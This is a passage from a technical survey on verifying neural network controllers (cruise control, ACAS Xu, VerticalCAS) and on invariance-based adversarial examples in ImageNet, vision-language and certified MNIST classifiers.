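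*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of programs that do this. The 2026 comparison had four programs and 12 benchmarks. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another car that starts 79 to 100 m ahead and suddenly brakes. The network controls the following car's acceleration and updates it every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. This minimum is about 52 m at the start.

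All four programs proved that it does. The program immrax took 0.1 seconds, JuliaReach 0.5, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. However, immrax analysed a slightly different system, in which the network updates the acceleration continuously.

The proof covers only those five seconds. According to the benchmark's equations, the front car is still moving at about 23 m/s at the end of that time, and still slowing down. In signal temporal logic, a language that Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, the operator "always" can carry a time interval. The cruise-control requirement is "always between 0 and 5 seconds", whereas with a control-invariant set one can prove "always" with no time limit.

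Calculating reachable sets over a longer period is difficult because errors accumulate. Each calculated set is usually larger than the true reachable set, and the next step starts from it. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, CORA's set grew so much within 40 seconds that CORA couldn't prove anything with it, although the simulated flights looked stable. Cutting the initial set into smaller pieces reduces the error but takes more computing time. For a small four-rotor drone, CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 boxes and needed 58 minutes. CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds, and JuliaReach wasn't precise enough to prove it.

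### A benchmark with unavoidable violations

The competition's second traffic example is VerticalCAS, a set of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The intruder flies level, 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending towards it. The networks give new advice every second. The specification requires the two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds.

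The pilot may follow the advice more or less sharply. CORA and CROWN-Reach covered two cases: the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. JuliaReach covered only the first case. The programs gave the same answer for every result they shared, and each result took less than 0.4 seconds.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
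|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

No advice could have prevented the violations at 28.5 feet per second, so retraining the network wouldn't help. The strongest acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. If the aircraft starts 133 feet above the intruder and the pilot immediately pulls up this hard, it is still only 97.5 feet above the intruder two seconds later, which violates the specification. These initial states therefore lie outside every control-invariant set for the specification.

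The aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation and still have 15 seconds left when the test ends, so the violations are not collisions. An engineer who reads only "violated" could waste time trying to repair the network when no better option existed.

### Searching backwards from a collision

A search can also start from the collisions and work backwards. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the 45 ACAS Xu networks, covering every speed and direction for which their designers had trained them. Their model is deliberately favourable to the networks:

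- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The drone also keeps a constant speed, and follows each advisory exactly and immediately.
- The sensors make no errors.

A collision means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same height. An encounter starts when they are more than 60,760 feet apart, before the system becomes active.

Bak and Tran changed the system in one respect. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The network can then receive only a limited number of different inputs, and the program can simply run it on each one. It doesn't have to analyse any ReLUs, so the size of the network hardly matters. The search works as follows:

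1. The program divides all possible collisions into small boxes. On the coarsest grid there are 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each box, it calculates where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the turn that the drone was making.
3. It runs the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states and keeps only the states in which a network really orders that turn.
4. It repeats the calculation from the states that remain. If it gets back to the start of an encounter, it has found a path to a collision. If no states remain for any box, the rounded system is safe.

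The search usually found a path in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one encounter, the intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving away from its path. The network's advice turns the drone back into that path, so the drone would have been safer without the system. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder's direction passes straight behind the drone and its angle jumps from −π to π, so the network receives a very different input even though the physical situation has barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

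They also proved that the rounded system avoids every collision in the model if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the search again found collisions, including one in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

The proof applies only to the rounded system, but engineers could make it apply to the real one by adding the same rounding step to the aircraft. The system would then behave like a large lookup table without storing one.

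One gap remains because the program checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot collision circle between checks. Since the search covers every starting distance, it would probably find a similar encounter with slightly different timing, but this isn't guaranteed. Bak and Tran say enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks would close the gap. Clavière and colleagues, whose forward method covers every instant, list the same gap as a weakness of an earlier ACAS Xu analysis.

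### How rarely random simulations find the collisions

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in the same model. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when both aircraft stayed at the same height, and 0.07 when they were changing height relative to each other.

The simulations also missed whole types of collision. At equal height, the fastest drone in any simulated collision flew at 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882. An engineer relying on the simulations might conclude that drones faster than 500 feet per second are safe.

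### Proofs from a known invariant set

The one-step check needs a control-invariant set, and control engineers have already found such sets for many systems. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse these results with a method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a formal proof that a range of actions is safe forever, and derives a specification that the network must choose one of these safe actions in every state of the invariant set. If a verifier proves that the network meets this specification, the safety proof also holds for the system controlled by the network.

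The main example is a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. If p is the gap between them and v their relative speed, the invariant set is p > 0 and v² ≤ 2bp, the same condition as for the braking car. The safe actions are full braking and any acceleration after which the car can still stop in time.

Most verifiers can't check this specification because they accept only linear conditions, and v² is not linear. Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, for such conditions. It encloses the curve v² = 2bp between straight lines and divides the inputs into pieces, so that an ordinary verifier can search each piece. The verifier may report false alarms because the straight lines don't match the curve exactly. But each alarm comes with a region in which no ReLU changes state, so the network is linear there. A general-purpose solver can then test the exact condition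 without representing the whole network.

The analysis took between 47 seconds and 5 minutes on three cruise-control networks. One network chose unsafe actions for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of them led to a crash in simulation. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting some of the training runs in the faulty regions. The retrained network was safe for trips of any length, except when the gap was below 0.08 and the relative speed was low.

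They also tried four programs that calculate forward reachable sets. The best of them took 711 seconds to prove that the retrained network was safe for 0.1 seconds on 0.009 per cent of the states. The new method took 124 seconds to prove it safe for all states and unlimited time. This difference is partly due to the invariant set, which comes from mathematicians' earlier work and narrows down what the verifier has to check. Teuber and colleagues tried to use the same set with one of the older programs, NNV, but had to approximate its curved edge with straight lines and leave out the states closest to it, where a wrong action is most dangerous. With some settings, NNV then reported that the original network was safe, although it was known to crash.

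### Exhaustive results for VerticalCAS

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to a larger version of VerticalCAS, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons in each network. They took the invariant set from an earlier proof about collision avoidance. They assumed that the intruder flies level, and they left out cases in which the network outputs "clear of conflict".

The analysis covered eight networks, one for each previous advisory. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In each of these, the program found the first fault after 2 to 83 minutes and took 3.7 to 5.5 hours to list all the faulty regions, of which there were between 5,259 and 49,428 per network.

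In one example, the network's advice switches from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more to descending at the same rate, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. This near-collision was avoidable, unlike the competition's violations at 28.5 feet per second, because the encounter started inside the invariant set and some other advice would have kept it there.

The two proofs don't extend to climbing or descending intruders. A partial search of such encounters found near-collisions for both networks that were safe against a level intruder.

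### Learned barrier functions

When no formula for an invariant set is known, a second neural network can learn one. This network computes a barrier function B(x), which is at most zero for states inside the set and positive outside it. For the braking car, a suitable function is

B = v²/(2b) − d.

At 20 m/s and 50 m, B is 40 − 50 = −10, because the car can stop 10 m before the obstacle.

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) names two properties that such a set must have. Constraint satisfaction means no state in the set is a failure. Forward invariance means some controller can keep the system in the set. A learned value function only approximates the right one, so the set it defines may lack either property.

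Suppose training produces B = v²/12 − d for a car that can brake at 5 m/s². At a speed of 18 m/s and a distance of 27 m, B is zero, so the state counts as safe, but the car needs 32.4 m to stop. After half a second of full braking, the speed is 15.5 m/s, the distance is 18.6 m, and B has risen to 1.4. Even the best action leads out of the set, so the state is a counterexample to forward invariance.

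*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* uses such counterexamples for training. This 2020 paper alternates between a learner, which fits a barrier function to sample states, and a verifier, which searches all states for a violation. Each violation goes into the next round of training. The learner may make mistakes, because the process succeeds only when the verifier proves that no violations remain.

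This training can produce a useless function that is positive everywhere, which has no counterexamples because it classifies no state as safe. Yang and colleagues saw some sets shrink during training until they disappeared. To prevent this, they look for harmless states from which the system enters the set in one step. These states are also safe, so the training rewards the network for including them.

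They obtained verified functions for all nine of their control tasks, which have two to six state variables. Verification is slow even at this size, and could take more than two hours for a fairly small network with four state variables.

VNN-COMP 2026 used these tasks in the cersyve benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe. Each file combines the barrier function, the controller, the constraints and the equations of motion in a single network, so a standard verifier can check both properties without simulating the system. The input region is the whole bounded state space, whereas most other benchmarks use a small ball around one image or a limited range of situations.

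### Errors in the model

The main objection to all these proofs is that they apply to a model, and the real system may behave differently. On a wet road, the car's brakes might manage only 3 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, is inside the set calculated for 5 m/s², but on this road it would still hit the obstacle at 10 m/s under full braking. The cruise-control proof by Teuber and colleagues sets the maximum braking to 100. If the units are metres and seconds, this is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the proof wouldn't cover an ordinary car.

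The timing of a network's updates can change whether it meets its specification. In the ARCH-COMP report, three programs proved that a network controls a pendulum correctly when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. With continuous updates, immrax found that the same network violates the specification because the pendulum reaches the permitted range too late.

Simplified models are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Bak and Tran acknowledge that a real system must handle pilot delays, sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders. If a system causes collisions even with perfect sensors and pilots who obey perfectly, it has a fault that isn't due to measurement errors. A proof of safety under the same assumptions is much weaker evidence that the real system is safe, because real conditions are harder.

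One reply is to include the uncertainty in the model. Suppose the brakes may be as weak as 3 m/s² and the sensor may overstate the distance by up to 2 m. The condition becomes v² ≤ 6(d − 2), where d is the measured distance. The proof still holds if the true braking and distance stay within these limits, but the car has to drive more slowly. At a measured distance of 50 m, its highest permitted speed falls from 22.4 to 17.0 m/s.

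Teuber and colleagues used a worst-case model of this kind for an airship that has to avoid obstacles in changing winds. With their network in control, the airship didn't crash in 30,000 simulated steps with random gusts. But the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, because certain sequences of gusts, which random winds almost never produce, could push the airship into an obstacle.

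### Fallback controllers

Another approach is to check each action while the system is running. Before the car carries out the network's choice, a small program calculates the next state. If that state is outside the invariant set, the program substitutes a fallback action known to be safe. In the first example, it would reject the acceleration of 2 m/s² and brake instead. A proof about the network is then unnecessary, because the fallback keeps the car in the set.

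Verifying the network in advance is still useful, because a fallback that often takes over makes the car brake abruptly, and a verifier can show where this will happen. For the retrained cruise-control network, the only region without a proof had tiny gaps and low relative speeds. Teuber and colleagues suggest using an emergency-braking controller there and the network everywhere else.

A fallback still depends on the model because it uses the same equations and sensor readings as the proof. The program could compare the predicted and measured speeds after each step. Half a second of full braking should slow the car by 2.5 m/s, so a drop of only 1.5 m/s would show that the road is slippery. But if the car began braking 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, it would already be too late to stop.

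Aircraft are harder to protect than cars because they can't stop and wait. Their fallback has to be a manoeuvre that stays safe whatever the intruder does. Bak and Tran note that no system can guarantee safety against an intruder that is faster than the drone and tries to hit it. An invariant set for collision avoidance therefore always depends on an assumption about how the other aircraft will fly.

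## ImageNet classifiers: different images with identical outputs

ImageNet is a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goose" and "cleaver". A network trained on it usually takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, and returns 1,000 scores, one per class. Researchers have constructed pictures of unrelated objects that get exactly the same 1,000 scores from such a network. People can see that the objects differ, so these pictures are invariant examples of one another.

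### Pre-images

The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. Jacobsen and colleagues compare inputs by their values in some hidden layer (their features), by their scores or by their labels, and each comparison gives its own pre-image.

Two pictures with equal features get equal scores, and two pictures with equal scores get the same label, but the reverse isn't true. For example, a network might label two pictures "goose" with confidences of 0.99 and 0.60, and a rule that refers doubtful pictures to a person could still separate them. No rule based on the scores can separate two pictures whose scores are all equal, and if their features are also equal, even retraining all the later layers won't separate them.

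Some images must share identical outputs because there are far more possible images than possible outputs. An image made of 150,528 values at 8 bits each has 1,204,224 bits, while 1,000 scores at 32 bits each have only 32,000. On average, at least 2^1,172,224 images share each combination of scores. Images would also share outputs if the values and scores were exact real numbers. Near a given image, keeping all 1,000 scores constant imposes 1,000 conditions on the 150,528 values, which typically leaves 149,528 independent directions in which the image can change.

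A classifier should often give different images identical outputs, since a goose in slightly dimmer light is still a goose. This is a fault only when a pre-image, the set of images that share an output, contains images that belong to different classes according to the oracle, which here is human judgement.

A task with a known formula shows when identical outputs are correct and when they are errors. Suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and radius 10, and the task is to identify the sphere. A classifier that computes the distance from the centre and compares it with 5.5 gives equal outputs for all points on one sphere, and is always right. Now suppose the classifier ignores the last number. If a point on the inner sphere has 0 as its last number, changing that number to 9.95 moves the point to the outer sphere, but the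 classifier still computes a distance of 1 and gives the same output, which is now wrong.

Random tests won't reveal this fault. The classifier mislabels a point on the outer sphere only if the point's last coordinate is beyond ±8.35, and the chance of that is below one in 10²⁵. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed on similar data that a classifier with this fault can label every test point correctly.

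### Running a network backwards

Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards, to find members of a pre-image without a search. Its simplest building block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs a and b + g(a), where g is a small network. Subtracting g(a) recovers b. For example, if g squares its input, the block turns (2, 3) into (2, 7), and 7 − 4 gives back 3. The complete network has as many outputs as inputs and loses no information.

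On ImageNet, 1,000 of the outputs serve as class scores. The decision doesn't use the others, which Jacobsen and colleagues call nuisance variables. Their method, metameric sampling, combines two pictures:

1. Run the network on picture A and keep the class scores.
2. Run it on picture B and keep the unused variables.
3. Put the two parts together and run the network backwards.

The new picture gets exactly the same scores as A but looks like B, apart from occasional coloured artefacts. A picture of almost anything can therefore have the same scores as a picture of a goose.

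The network mislabels 29.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation pictures, which is within the range of three ordinary networks: 24.7 per cent for ResNet-50, 28.7 per cent for VGG19 and 30.4 per cent for ResNet-18.

Ordinary networks can't run backwards, so for ResNet-152 Jacobsen and colleagues used a search. They started from a picture of another class and changed its pixels over 3,000 steps of gradient descent to minimise the mean squared difference between its 1,000 scores and those of the reference picture. The two pictures again showed different things but had approximately the same scores. For both networks, the evidence consists of example pictures. The researchers did not ask a panel of people to label them, so "almost any image" is their judgement rather than a measured rate.

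### Evidence that training leaves unused

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is −log p when the network assigns probability p to an image's correct class. Once a few features bring p close to 1, using more evidence hardly lowers the loss.

They demonstrated this with a modified set of handwritten digits, in which the position of one extra pixel identifies the digit. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. The pixel provides all of this information, and the digit's shape provides nearly all of it. A network that uses only the pixel can therefore reach the lowest possible loss, but it fails when the pixel is removed, even though the shape is still there.

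Their alternative loss adds a second classifier, which reads the label from the unused variables:

loss = −log p(correct label from the scores) + log q(correct label from the unused variables).

Training adjusts the second classifier to raise q and the network to lower it. If the unused variables contain no information about the label, all of that information must be in the scores. Another term pushes the scores and the unused variables towards statistical independence.

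The table gives the percentage of errors after the extra clue was removed or, for background textures, paired with digits at random.

| Extra clue during training | ResNet, cross-entropy | Invertible network, cross-entropy | Invertible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 73.8 | 57.1 | 34.7 |
| Background texture | 87.8 | 73.7 | 60.0 |

Jacobsen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 38 percentage points, but that figure compares two different architectures. For the same invertible network, the new loss reduced errors by 22 and 14 points.

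The new loss hardly changed the error rate on unmodified digits, which went from 0.39 to 0.38 per cent. After training with this loss, metameric sampling changed only a digit's style, whereas after ordinary training it could turn any digit into any other. But the unused variables still held information about the digit's class. A classifier that read only those variables got 72 per cent of test digits right, where chance is 10 per cent. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, the variables must hold at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. The theorem behind the method assumes that they hold none, so it doesn't strictly apply to the trained network. The team tested the loss only on digits, not on ImageNet.

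### Level set traversal

A level set contains all inputs for which a network has the same confidence in a given class. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for moving through such sets in ordinary networks. The method starts at a source picture, for example of a goose, and moves towards a target picture, such as one of a dog, while the network's confidence in "goose" stays high.

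The confidence changes fastest along the gradient g, and small steps at right angles to g leave it almost unchanged. At each step, the program subtracts the current picture from the target, removes the part of the difference that lies along g, and moves the picture by 1 per cent of what remains.

With two pixels, suppose g = (1, 1) and the difference between the target and the current image is (3, 1). The part along g is (2, 2). Subtracting it leaves (1, −1), and the step is (0.01, −0.01). Because the level set is curved, the program also adds a tiny step that raises the confidence again. It stops early if the confidence drops more than 0.2 below its starting value.

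Removing one direction is a severe restriction in two dimensions but a slight one in a picture, which has 150,528. If the program removed nothing, every 100 steps would shrink the distance to the target to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of its previous value. In a test on a standard ResNet-50, the average distance after 200 steps was 0.052, which is also 37 per cent of the 0.141 measured after 100. Holding the confidence in "goose" constant therefore hardly slowed the approach to the dog.

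Balasubramanian and colleagues used about 1,000 source images, with five random targets each, and 400 steps. They tested standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and of DeiT-S, a vision transformer. Adversarial training uses images altered to cause errors, here by at most 4/255 (about 0.016) per pixel value.

| Network | Typical pixel difference from target | Largest pixel difference | Confidence at source | Mean confidence on straight path | Mean confidence over triangle |
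|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The typical difference is the root mean square difference over all pixel values. A difference of 0.008 is about 2 of the 255 brightness levels, so the final picture looks like the dog. The straight path runs from the source to the final picture, and the triangle's corners are the source and two final pictures.

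Average confidence over the triangle was much higher for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the standard one. The adversarially trained network's final images stayed further from the targets, but this doesn't explain the gap. Its confidence was 0.83 at a distance of 0.029, while the standard network's was 0.61 at 0.019 and only 0.70 even when its traversal stopped further away, at 0.052. For DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered the average confidence.

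These figures measure how constant the network's output is, but they don't count invariant examples. Many points inside a triangle are blends of a goose and two other objects, and people may have no sensible label for them. Balasubramanian and colleagues used formulas for image similarity instead of human judges.

### Model metamers and human recognition

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks and asked people to recognise them. To make each metamer, they started from random noise and adjusted it until its features at a chosen stage of the network matched those of a natural picture. The procedure did not steer the result towards another class. They accepted a metamer only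 if its features matched the original's far more closely than the features of random pairs of pictures match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

Participants then chose one of 16 categories for each picture. For all ten standard networks, metamers from early stages were easy to recognise, but recognition fell at later stages and was nearly at chance (one in 16) by the last. Many late-stage metamers look like noise. Networks that learned without labels gave similar results, as did networks for recognising spoken words.

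Such a noise picture is an invariant example if it belongs to the "garbage class" of Tramèr and colleagues, but it is an adversarial example in the table by Xu, Ruan and Huang.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as natural pictures. Adding random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones during training did not help. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant link between a network's robustness and how recognisable its metamers were. Two modified versions of an older network, AlexNet, were equally robust, yet one had far more recognisable metamers.

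Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers too, which suggests that each network has its own invariances. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by matching the features of several networks in turn. Groups of convolutional networks, such as ResNets, produced recognisable metamers even at late stages, but groups of vision transformers did not. The study measured recognisability by the output of other classifiers, so its results support the idea only indirectly for human viewers.

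Humans may have peculiar invariances as well, but nobody can read out a brain's features to construct its metamers. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) instead altered a picture step by step along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and used each participant's answers to find when the change became visible. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than in its late ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well at early stages, while Feather and colleagues found the largest mismatch at late stages. The two experiments measure different abilities, since Kamao's participants had to tell pictures apart and Feather's had to name what they saw.

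### Vision-language models that report the usual number

Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, can also have colliding features. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) describes very different pictures that have almost identical features in ImageBind, a model that handles several kinds of data. These pictures therefore get the same class.

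Other errors occur even though the features differ. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things, such as by giving a chicken a third leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked five commercial models to count. All five answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the edited ones, they were right 17 per cent of the time on average, and 76 per cent of their answers would have been correct for the unedited pictures. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2 per cent. People with limited time scored between about 45 and 96 per cent, so some of the questions are hard for people too.

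A simple classifier could count the legs with 95 per cent accuracy using only the features from the models' image-processing part. The features therefore included the extra leg, and the error arose later, when the language part produced the answer. Outsiders can't access the five commercial models' features, so this measurement must come from other models. Removing the background, which makes the subject less familiar, raised the commercial models' accuracy to 38 per cent.

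Newer tests gave similar results. In *CounterCount* (2026), the accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6 per cent on normal pictures to 49.5 per cent on edited ones, while people stayed close to perfect. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's counting accuracy fell from 93.2 to 15.1 per cent, and 84.5 per cent of its answers on edited pictures matched the usual expectation. The effect depends on the type of picture. In the same benchmark's industry category, GPT-5 did better on edited pictures (85.1 per cent) than on the originals (72.6 per cent). GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its results may not apply to the newest models.

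### Are these only misclassified pictures?

If invariance means only an equal label, and there is no limit on distance, then "invariant example" is just another name for a misclassified picture. As the first section explained, any misclassified picture is then an invariant example of some correctly labelled one. This covers almost all of the 24.7 per cent of validation pictures that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Conversely, if two pictures get the same label but have different correct answers, the network must be wrong about at least one of them.

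The objection also weakens the results of level set traversal on standard networks. The final picture differs from a photograph of a dog by about two brightness levels, so it is also a sensitivity adversarial example of that dog. The traversal does add a straight path from the goose to this picture along which confidence in "goose" stays high, though it collapses slightly beyond the picture. On the straight line between a natural picture and the result of an ordinary attack, confidence in the shared label usually falls to nearly zero.

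Identical scores are a more serious problem than identical labels. A classifier may give an ordinary misclassified picture low confidence, which a person or another program could use as a warning. If a picture of a dog gets the same 1,000 scores as a clear picture of a goose, the output contains no such warning.

In the counting tests, the reference picture also helps to explain the error. If we know only that a model miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog, we might expect it to answer three, four or six. If we compare the picture with one of a normal dog, we would predict four, and the models' answers mostly follow this pattern. Limiting the distance between the two pictures also gives the reference a meaning, and the case of certified MNIST networks depends on this limit.

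### Two effects of robust training

Adversarial training made ResNet-50's metamers more recognisable but also kept its confidence high over a larger region. A toy classifier with two inputs shows how both can happen.

Let x1 describe an animal's visible shape and x2 a faint pattern that people don't notice. People see a goose if x1 is positive and a dog if it is negative. The network classifies images using a single feature, z = x1 + 10·x2. A goose at (0.3, 0) has z = 0.3. A dog at (−2, 0) has z = −2, but raising x2 by 0.23 gives it z = 0.3 as well. The network then produces the same output for both images, although the second still looks like the same dog.

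Now suppose training requires the label to stay constant when each input changes by up to 0.8. A change of 0.8 in x2 would shift z by 8, so training removes x2 and leaves z = x1. Two pictures then share a feature only if they have the same visible shape. People give such pictures the same label, so pictures from different classes no longer collide.

But the requirement also applies to x1. If the lowest x1 among the training geese is 0.3 and the highest among the training dogs is −2, the network must output "goose" for x1 down to −0.5 and "dog" for x1 up to −1.2. A threshold of −0.5 satisfies both conditions. The network then labels the picture (−0.3, 0) "goose", although people see a dog. Its feature value of −0.3 differs from that of every real goose, so a test that matches features, like the one by Feather and colleagues, would not find it.

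## MNIST: certified networks that miss a change of digit

Certified robustness is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a set distance of a reference input. In the toy example with geese and dogs, requiring a constant label over too large a distance made the network call a dog a goose. Tramèr and colleagues showed the same failure in real networks that classify MNIST's handwritten digits. They changed pictures until people read a different digit, but kept each change within the distance over which the network's label was supposed to stay constant.

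### Invariant examples within a fixed distance

Tramèr and colleagues count a changed picture as an invariant example only if it lies within a set distance ε of a correctly labelled picture x, the network gives both pictures the same label, and people recognise a different digit in the changed one. An unreadable smear therefore doesn't count.

Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns a picture x into another digit. If a proof shows that the network's label stays the same for all changes up to ε\*(x) or beyond, that range includes a picture of another digit, which the network must mislabel. An attacker can therefore look for invariant examples without access to the network, by finding a small change that alters what people see.

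### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues used two measures of distance. One counts the pixels that change, and the other is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Their program for changing few pixels works as follows:

1. It takes a test picture, such as an 8, and collects the training pictures of all other digits.
2. It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes these pictures slightly, and picks the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose this is a 3.
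3. It marks the pixels in which the 8 and the 3 differ by more than 0.5 and groups them into regions.
4. It applies every combination of regions to the 8. Three regions give eight candidates.
5. A generative network, which has learned what each digit looks like, scores the candidates so that the program can choose one without asking a person.

Leaving out the unnecessary regions halved the size of the change on average. The successful pictures differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

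The program for the other measure is simpler. It picks a similar digit as the target, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, aligns a picture of it with the original, and moves each pixel towards the target by at most ε. When ε is 0.4, a new stroke can only reach a brightness of 0.4 and an old stroke can fade from 1 only to 0.6, so the result is often a faint new digit on top of the old one. One of the researchers therefore also edited 50 test pictures by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

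### What 40 people saw

Forty people then each labelled 100 pictures, half of them unmodified. A change to a picture counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of its labellers agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Pictures | Successful changes (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 |
| Few pixels, automated | 55 |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automated | 21 |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, handmade | 26 |
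| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automated | 37 |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, handmade | 88 |

Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and over 90 per cent of people agreed on the other two.

The 55 per cent is probably too high under the stated rule. According to the paper, people agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 pictures, agreed on the old digit for 34 and reached no agreement on 18, which adds up to 107. The earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. The higher number may include pictures for which the most common answer was a new digit but fewer than 70 per cent of people chose it. The earlier version also reports 14 successes for the automated changes of 0.3, although its table gives 21 per cent.

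### A correct proof of the wrong specification

The certified network comes from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which trains networks using bounds on their scores, similar to the linear bounds in the ACAS Xu section. A test picture counts as verified if the bounds rule out every wrong label throughout the norm ball. For changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the network's certified accuracy was 87 per cent.

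Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 automated pictures with changes of 0.4. It gave the original label for 96 of them, but its labels matched people's on only 63 per cent (60 in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade pictures, its labels matched people's on 12 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing among ten digits.

These two figures depend almost entirely on how people labelled the pictures. People changed the label on 37 per cent of the automated pictures and 88 per cent of the handmade ones, so a network that always keeps the original label would agree with them on 63 and 12 per cent. The proof guarantees that the network keeps the original label on most pictures, so anyone could have roughly predicted the result without running the network.

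If the proof covers 87 per cent of test pictures and a person can change the digit in 88 per cent, both must be true of at least 75 per cent, assuming that the 50 handmade pictures are typical. For each picture in that overlap, the proof guarantees that the network gets the changed version wrong.

The proof itself contains no error. It establishes the specification

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 0.4, the network's label for x′ is the digit in x.

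But some of these x′ show a different digit, so a network can meet the specification only by misclassifying them. A network that labelled the handmade pictures as people do would violate the specification. At this distance, its correct answers would lower its certified accuracy and so count against it in a ranking by that measure.

Certified accuracy has other limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that robustness proofs cover only the pictures in the test set. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness varies between networks that differ only in their random seed, and by more than most published improvements. A seed that did better than average on one test set didn't necessarily do so on a second.

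### Undefended and robust networks

Tramèr and colleagues compared robust networks with an undefended ResNet-18 to test whether the altered pictures are just so odd that any network would misread them. The table shows the percentage of successfully changed pictures for which each network gave the new digit, as people did. It includes only changes of a kind and size that the network's defence is meant to cover.

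| Network | Few pixels | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Sparse (built for few-pixel changes) | 38 | – | – |
| ABS | 58 | 14 | 18 |
| Binary-ABS | 47 | 0 | 8 |
| Adversarially trained, up to 0.3 | – | 0 | – |

ABS stands for "analysis by synthesis", and Binary-ABS is a version that first turns each picture into pure black and white. Against sensitivity adversarial examples with changes of 0.3, the networks rank in nearly the reverse order. The undefended network classified none correctly, Binary-ABS 77 per cent and the adversarially trained network 92 per cent.

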